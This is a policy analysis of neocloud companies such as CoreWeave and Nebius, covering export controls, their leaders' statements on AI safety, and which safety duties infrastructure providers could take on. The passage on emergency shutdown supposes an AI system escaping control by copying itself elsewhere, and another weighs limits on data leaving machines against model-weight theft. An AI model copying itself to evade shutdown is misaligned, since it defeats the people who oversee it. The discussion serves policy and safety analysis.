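Nvidia gains from almost any sale, including sales to China. The Stack's *Why CoreWeave thinks software wins AI business* quotes Huang telling analysts in 2025 that "China's AI moves on with or without U.S. chips" and that export controls should not drive AI developers to rivals. CoreWeave's statement describes China as a competitor to which the United States risks losing ground, and does not ask for sales to China.

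A neocloud's interests differ from Nvidia's because it buys chips rather than sells them. When chips are scarce, foreign buyers leave fewer for American neoclouds and push up the price. Intrator told Fortune (2025) that the main constraint on AI was a "physical bottleneck" in getting the most powerful computing to the leading developers, not funding or policy. CoreWeave should welcome limits on exports if that bottleneck is a shortage of chips, but extra chips would not help much if it is a shortage of buildings and electricity. The second explanation fits better, since CoreWeave had cut its revenue forecast the month before over a contractor's delay in finishing a data centre.

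The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other arms-embargoed countries. Nvidia opposed it, while Microsoft and Amazon supported it, according to The Wall Street Journal. As large chip buyers, Microsoft and Amazon stood to gain in the same way as a neocloud. Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025, but the certification that BIS now requires for H200 sales follows a similar principle.

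The first weeks of the November 2026 rule suggest that neoclouds can also lose from export limits. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, owners have put thousands of B300s up for sale, many meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, and Asian data centres are looking for American customers instead. B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month. The rule may not have caused all of that drop, but one would expect prices to fall when a large group of customers has to leave the market.

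Cheaper chips help a neocloud that is about to buy, but cheaper rentals hurt one that has already bought. Multi-year contracts with large customers partly protect CoreWeave. A company that rents by the hour has to match the lower price at once, while its debt payments stay the same. Lenders may also worry, because a GPU that loses resale value is worse collateral. A neocloud executive could therefore sincerely oppose export limits for reasons unrelated to pleasing Nvidia.

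The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Nvidia has objected to building tracking features or remote "kill switches" into its products. Location checks should be a small burden for a neocloud with data centres abroad, because its chips stay in the same building for years. The checks would also help an honest company prove that it had not passed any chips on. The main drawback would be the risk of hackers finding a flaw in the feature.

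### Why Nebius is in a different position

Nebius's Dutch headquarters made little difference under the diffusion rule. The Netherlands was in the top tier, so Nebius could have applied for the same general authorisation as CoreWeave and would not have had to keep half its computing power in the United States. It would have needed that authorisation, or room under the national caps, for large sites in Iceland and Israel, middle-tier countries where it announced capacity in 2025.

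The November 2026 rule favours American companies more strongly than the old tier system did. CoreWeave could build a data centre in Malaysia under the exclusion for companies with US headquarters, if it qualified, while Nebius would need a licence for the same chips. Arkady Volozh of Nebius therefore has a commercial reason to prefer the tier system in some places, even though industry opposed it as the more restrictive of the two. This is an inference from where Nebius is based, and his own opinion may differ.

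Sellers of Nvidia's chips now restrict neoclouds more than the law does. Nvidia had said it would not sell to companies that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms. Since the November rule, sellers have told neoclouds they will not supply them if any capacity goes to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report relayed by Stan. The rule lets a data centre provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H100s before the remote access control applies.

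## What have they said about the dangers of advanced AI and who should manage them?

Neocloud leaders have said little in public about the dangers of advanced AI. Michael Intrator of CoreWeave has said guard rails are needed as well as a lead, and he told senators that his company works below the level where questions about AI content arise. Chase Lochmiller of Crusoe, and Arkady Volozh and Roman Chernin of Nebius, have talked about more capable AI mainly as a source of demand.

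A search of interviews, news stories and company pages found no comments from these four about who should pay for harm that a model causes, or about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. The search did not cover Vipul Ved Prakash of Together AI or Michel Combes and Stephen Balaban of Lambda, so they may have expressed views that this section leaves out.

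### What Intrator told the Senate

In his opening statement at the May 2025 hearing "Winning the AI Race", Intrator asked Congress for four things: predictable policy for investors, faster permits and more electricity, access to foreign markets, and partnerships with government to train workers. None concerned the safety of AI models. Senator John Fetterman asked about the singularity, the idea that AI might start improving itself faster than people can follow, but he put the question to Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025).

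Intrator supported a government role in setting AI standards. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards, to set standards for AI. Intrator, Lisa Su of AMD and Brad Smith of Microsoft said yes, while Altman thought it unnecessary but possibly helpful. Intrator's reason was that standards give "a common vocabulary, which allows for acceleration", according to the text published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

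Cantwell compared such standards to the protocols behind the web, which let different companies' products work together. A safety standard might instead set out the tests a model must pass before release. NIST could work on both kinds, but Intrator spoke only about speed and agreement, so his "yes" is poor evidence that he wants safety tests.

Senator Eric Schmitt asked Intrator how the United States could avoid Europe's approach to online speech, and worried that AI might police misinformation. Intrator first talked about how hard it is to invest under many national rules. When Schmitt said he meant content, Intrator replied that his company's role was "really kind of below that", and that OpenAI and Microsoft would get more attention because of their place in the industry. This is a reasonable answer about speech, since CoreWeave does not decide what ChatGPT tells its users. Schmitt did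 not ask who should stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon, and we can't infer Intrator's view on that from his answer.

Earlier in the hearing, Senator Ted Cruz had asked how harmful it would be to require European-style government approval. Altman called the idea disastrous, and Su and Smith agreed. Intrator said only that "a patchwork of regulatory overlays" would cause friction. He later told Senator Cynthia Lummis that a company could make an enormous investment and find it trapped in a place whose rules prevented its full use.

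This worry is more serious for a neocloud than for a developer. A developer can move a training run to another state, but a building full of GPUs has to stay where it is, and the owner still has to repay the loans. State rules for clouds are also a real possibility. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to record the business purpose of customers who rented enough computing to train a very large model, and to be able to shut those customers' machines down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and Cruz later criticised it at the hearing.

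However, a single national law with the same duties would remove the patchwork, so Intrator's objection is more about who makes the rules than how strict they are. Lummis did ask whether any witness disagreed with Altman, who wanted one light federal framework, and none spoke up, but their silence is weak evidence that they agreed.

### The slowdown debate of September 2026

Sixteen months later, some of the neoclouds' largest customers were asking for restraint. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a plan for slowing AI development, and Altman also said he supported pacing it. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the leading developers, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. Amodei also wanted governments to coordinate the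 slowdown, including with authoritarian states, and admitted that China's cooperation would be hard to get.

Investors saw that this could hurt companies that rent out training clusters. Neocloud and data centre shares fell sharply, and the research firm Bernstein judged CoreWeave the most exposed to a slowdown in training, according to Insider Monkey's *Bernstein Flags CoreWeave as Most Exposed to an AI Training Slowdown*. Signed contracts would protect much of CoreWeave's revenue for a while, but the company has to persuade lenders that customers will want more clusters later.

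Intrator's only known remark on pacing appears in *Michael Intrator*, a profile on the website CEOInterviews.AI, which does not say when or where he made it. He called an unnamed narrative "deeply misunderstood", said it was imperative to "remain at the forefront" of AI, and described pacing as "a rather narrow definition". He also said "you also need to build guard rails", but the published quotation ends before he explains what they should do. The word "pacing" suggests he was responding to the September debate.

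In that remark, he accepts some kind of safeguard and puts keeping the lead first. He does not say whether the safeguards should be voluntary, who should build them or what they should prevent. In a Fox Business interview in the autumn, he called AI "the battleground" between China and the United States and asked whether America would do what was necessary to stay ahead.

Intrator's concern about the lead is a good argument against the United States slowing down alone. It is weaker against Amodei's proposal, because if China slowed down too, the gap between the two countries could stay roughly the same. The difficulty would be checking that everyone complied. Inspectors would need to know which large clusters were training new models and which were only running finished ones, and neoclouds own many of those clusters. In the remarks above, neocloud leaders don't discuss letting inspectors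 in.

### What the leaders of Crusoe and Nebius have said

Lochmiller discussed the future of AI with Chris Donahoe of the communications firm Edelman Smithfield in July 2024. According to Crusoe's *The future of AI depends on building infrastructure today* (2024), he expected businesses to use AI for analysis, coding and sales, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) to become "more pervasive". AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In a March 2026 interview, he argued that electricity was holding back AI infrastructure more than chips were, and that the shortage of electricians and other skilled workers was just as serious.

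In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* in January 2025, Volozh was asked about the global AI race and Nebius's role in it. He said that about half of the world's AI chips went to the big model developers, which were racing to reach AGI first. He presented Nebius as an alternative supplier that gives customers "freedom of choice", and did not comment on whether racing was dangerous.

Chernin, a co-founder of Nebius and its chief business officer, has said more about how the industry should develop. In an interview that appears to date from spring 2026, he rejected the idea that only open or only closed models can succeed, according to 张 in *AI云新贵”Nebius CEO：“四层架构”对抗巨头*. He valued open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, mainly because customers can train them further. He expected specialised versions to outperform general frontier models in fields such as life sciences and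 cybersecurity.

These are also two of the fields where people worry most about misuse. Extra training that makes an open model better at designing drugs or finding software flaws may also make it more useful to an attacker, and the original developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But defenders need good tools too, and a hospital or small security firm may not be able to afford a closed model. Chernin was discussing cost and performance and did not weigh these risks against the benefits.

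He also named concentration as the biggest threat to Nebius. If three to five giant companies controlled everything, he said, Nebius could only serve them at the physical level. *Nebius Co-Founder on AI Infrastructure Bubbles*, from The Transcript Desk, also lists consolidation as the company's largest strategic risk. Some people who worry about advanced AI also fear that a few companies could gain too much power. Chernin's stated concern was Nebius's room to grow, but the same policies might address both concerns.

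### Is a neocloud really below the level where safety is decided?

Intrator's phrase suggests a broader argument, which he did not make, that infrastructure companies should leave safety to the developers whose models they host. This is partly right. Smith told the Senate that OpenAI runs its own safety process, that OpenAI and Microsoft then decide together whether a model is safe to deploy, and that teams attack Microsoft's products before release to find weaknesses. All of that work requires access to the model, and a company that only rents out GPUs normally has neither that access nor the staff to do the tests.

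Giving a neocloud access to its customers' models could even make things worse. Inspecting the models would require access to customers' files, and a spy could bribe or impersonate each additional person who had it. Customers also have legitimate secrets, such as medical records and unreleased products. And if a neocloud refused a customer on its own judgement, the customer might simply go to a less careful rival.

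But a provider can do several useful things without testing a model or reading a customer's data. Some require the provider to know more than others about what the customer is trying to do.

| What the provider could do | What it has to know | Does it need the customer's purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights from theft | Who can reach the machines and how much data leaves them | No |
| Notice a very large run | How many GPUs the customer uses, and for how long | No, but judging the danger requires more than size |
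| Refuse a customer whom the law bars | The customer's identity and owners | Usually not |
| Refuse a dangerous project | What the customer plans to do | Yes |
| Cut off a system in an emergency | Which machines to stop, and whether the request is genuine | No |

The case for a duty on neoclouds is strongest for protecting model weights from theft. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy a model with a trillion one-byte weights in about 13 minutes. If the provider limited outgoing data from those machines to 10 megabits a second, the copy would take about nine days, leaving far more time to catch the thief. A busy public service would need a higher limit, so the provider would have to agree on the figure with the customer, but they wouldn't have to discuss what the model was for. Open-weight models don't need this protection, because anyone can already download them.

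Very large runs are also easy to notice, as the earlier example of a 91-day run showed. A rule could require the provider to report them without having to judge the risk.

The argument for leaving safety to others is strongest when it comes to refusing dangerous projects. A biology company and a would-be bioterrorist might rent the same GPUs and run similar software, and the terrorist would lie about their purpose. Asking customers to state their purpose still has some value, because a provider that later discovers a lie has grounds to end the contract.

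A provider's power to shut down machines in an emergency is its most relevant power if people lose control of an AI system. Developers can normally stop their own models, so a provider would need to disconnect the machines mainly if a developer could not or would not act. That would fail if the system had already copied itself elsewhere. The provider would also need to know in advance whose shutdown orders to obey, because a forged request could take an honest customer offline.

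Neoclouds are also becoming more involved in how models are built and run. In October 2026 CoreWeave launched Forge, a set of tools for training, evaluating and improving models, as it tried to grow beyond the "neocloud" label. Chernin described four layers of business at Nebius: bare machines for customers such as Microsoft and Meta, a shared cloud for research teams, a service that runs about 60 open models, and a planned service for AI agents. Customers of the agent service would submit a task, and Nebius's software would choose which models to use.

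A company that runs an open model for its customers arguably makes safety decisions itself, because it chooses which models to offer, can filter requests and can close an abuser's account. Together AI also sells this kind of service. The host may be the only company able to intervene, since the developer has no control over copies of an open model. A determined user could still rent plain GPUs and run the same model without the filters, so these measures would mostly stop people who lack the skill or patience to do that.

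### The accord, the Paris Call and the bills in Congress

Governments have so far aimed their general AI safety measures at developers more than at neoclouds. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) lists six companies that had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe, Nebius and Together AI are not among them.

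Nvidia joined even though it is further removed from most finished AI products than a neocloud is, which weakens the argument that supplying hardware is a reason to stay out. But Nvidia also releases its own models, and that may be why it joined.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft; the other seven still need to be checked for neoclouds. Sharing alerts would suit a neocloud well, since it may be the first to notice a break-in that affects several customers.

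Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

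Whether neocloud leaders have reacted to these proposals also still needs to be checked. Intrator's Senate answers suggest he would probably object that none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so the patchwork he warned about could remain. The SAFE AI Act could affect his business more directly, because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Developers under such a limit might rent fewer new training clusters. The liability provision, by contrast, could help neoclouds if it made clear that the developer pays.

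### Where they have offered to help write the rules

Neocloud leaders have made specific offers on electricity and the siting of data centres. On 7 November 2026, Intrator wrote to Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, who had campaigned on pausing new data centres until the state had rules for them. He offered to work with her team on finishing projects that already had permits and on setting clear, lasting standards for new ones, according to *CoreWeave asks Texas governor-elect to let permitted data centres finish* (Constantin, 2026). Carl Holshouser, CoreWeave's head of government affairs, added that families should not pay for new power lines and plants, and new sites should protect local water and power.

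The offer fits CoreWeave's interests, because companies that already hold permits gain an advantage if their projects can continue while new ones wait. Holshouser said Hinojosa had made clear that permitted projects could be completed, but Constantin could not find a statement from her saying so. The standards could still be good for Texans, particularly if they settle who pays for the grid before construction begins.

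Crusoe has also made a ratepayer protection pledge, in which it says that data centres with their own power plants will be able to send surplus electricity to the local grid, which should lower household rates, according to TBPN Digest's *Crusoe CEO Chase Lochmiller on AI infrastructure bottlenecks* (2026). The benefit depends on how much surplus there is and when it arrives. A site that uses 100 megawatts and can generate 120 normally has 20 to spare. If a 40-megawatt generator fails, the site is 20 short and has to draw on the grid or cut its own use. Neighbours gain most if the surplus comes on hot afternoons, when electricity is scarce, and could lose if the data centre has to draw on the grid at those times.

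Neoclouds have more reason to be forthcoming here than on AI safety, because a state can stop them from building. Greg Abbott, the outgoing governor of Texas, had already ordered regulators in August to pause new grid connections and begin auditing data centres.
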